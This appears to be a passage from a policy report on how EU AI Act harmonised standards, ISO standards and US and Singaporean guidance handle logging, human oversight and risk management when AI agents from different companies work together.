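Providers may have a harmonised logging standard only three months before the Annex III rules apply. The catalogue entry for the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date. According to Digital Policy Alert, EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption on 12 July to legal effect on 14 October. If prEN 18229-1 is published on schedule and takes equally long, it will have legal effect around the start of September 2027.

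CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to save time by letting delayed drafts skip the final vote after a positive consultation. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version, so a known weakness could remain in the first one. The process has also been criticized for secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked on 27 November to make the development of these standards more open.

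The logging draft would help an investigator examine one agent. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to use a system's own logs to reconstruct how it was working. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A logged event can also be something that should have happened but didn't, such as a score the assessment agent never returned. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and its source.

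This definition doesn't cover the whole hiring chain. The agency and the assessment company could each use their own logs to prove that their agent worked as intended, even if no common identifier linked a score to a rejected applicant. The draft's contents list has no section on combining logs from different companies.

The human oversight draft has a similar limit. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes functions to disregard, override or reverse an output and to put the system in a safe state. It also covers reaction times, overloaded overseers and tests for excessive trust in AI. These subjects are sensible, given how many dangerous commands testers approved in Anthropic's experiment. But if a recruiter at the agency reverses a rejection after the manufacturer has filled the job, the applicant still doesn't get it. Until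 the standard is ready, providers can use interim recommendations from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025).

The risk management draft comes closest to dealing with other companies' agents. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. The provider of a high-risk agent that follows the draft would therefore have to consider what happens when its agent interacts with an unfamiliar one, such as one that replies late or sends false information. The draft also covers testing, including tests in real-world conditions, but it lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable and does not require the counterparty to help with the tests.

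### The ISO standards on logging and oversight

Two international standards cover the same subjects as Articles 12 and 14. Smith (2026), one of Nannini's co-authors, reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, had reached its final draft by June 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *AI system logging*, the standard contains common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model. The European logging draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its requirements.

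A common information model would make the three companies' logs easier to combine, because an auditor wouldn't have to translate between formats. But it wouldn't require the assessment company to share its logs with the agency.

ISO/IEC 42105 gives guidance on human oversight. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* lists the standard as under publication, the last production stage, which takes up to seven weeks. Nannini and colleagues criticise an earlier draft for assuming that a single system presents its results to a human reviewer. The human resources manager who approves five names fits that description, but never sees the 60 applicants whom the agency's agent dropped.

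Companies can adopt both standards voluntarily, but an ISO standard doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the Act unless the EU cites it. Nannini and colleagues add that ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to other people. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is therefore a poor substitute for EN 18286.

### Guidance in other countries

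The US has a standards programme for agents but no comparable federal law. NIST launched the programme on 17 February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Its aims are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The programme is not legally binding, but it concerns more than one organisation because NIST wants agents to work together across different systems.

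At the launch, NIST directed companies to two consultations, one on agent security and one on the earlier concept paper about identity and authorisation. It also planned meetings from April on obstacles to adoption in particular industries, and promised research and guidelines. NIST's planned baseline requirements for agent identity would help the carrier in the bearings order, but no carrier can rely on them yet.

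In January 2026, Singapore published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) calls a playbook. It advises companies to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people accountable, add technical controls and prepare users. It partly addresses other organisations by recommending that companies settle responsibilities with outside parties such as model developers and vendors. That would help the manufacturer deal with the company that sold it a buying agent, but it would help less with a selling agent that works for someone else.

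Hogan Lovells also lists guidance from government agencies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US on adopting agents. This guidance can help a manufacturer introduce its own agent safely, but it isn't binding, so it can't make a supplier share its logs or obey a stop message.

### Coverage across companies

The table below lists the main document for each thing companies need when their agents work together. "Law" refers to the AI Act's high-risk rules. These rules don't apply to an order for bearings, and they don't take effect for hiring or credit until December 2027.

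| Need | Main document | Status | What it leaves open across companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message format | A2A version 1.0 | Published standard, from industry | Whether a partner uses it, or China's protocol instead |
| Shared meaning | UN/EDIFACT, for common business terms | Published standard | What agents mean by other terms, such as "authorised" |
| Identity | The IETF WIMSE group's document on agent authentication | Draft | Whose keys to trust at first contact |
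| Delegation | Reece's requirements and several competing IETF designs | Draft | Which design every company in a chain should accept |
| Records | AI Act, Article 12 | Law | Who joins the companies' logs, and how |
| Human approval | AI Act, Article 14 | Law | How another company can check that a person approved an action |
| Stopping | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law | How a stop at one company reaches the others |
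| Joint testing | None | None | Who must take part, who pays and who sees the results |
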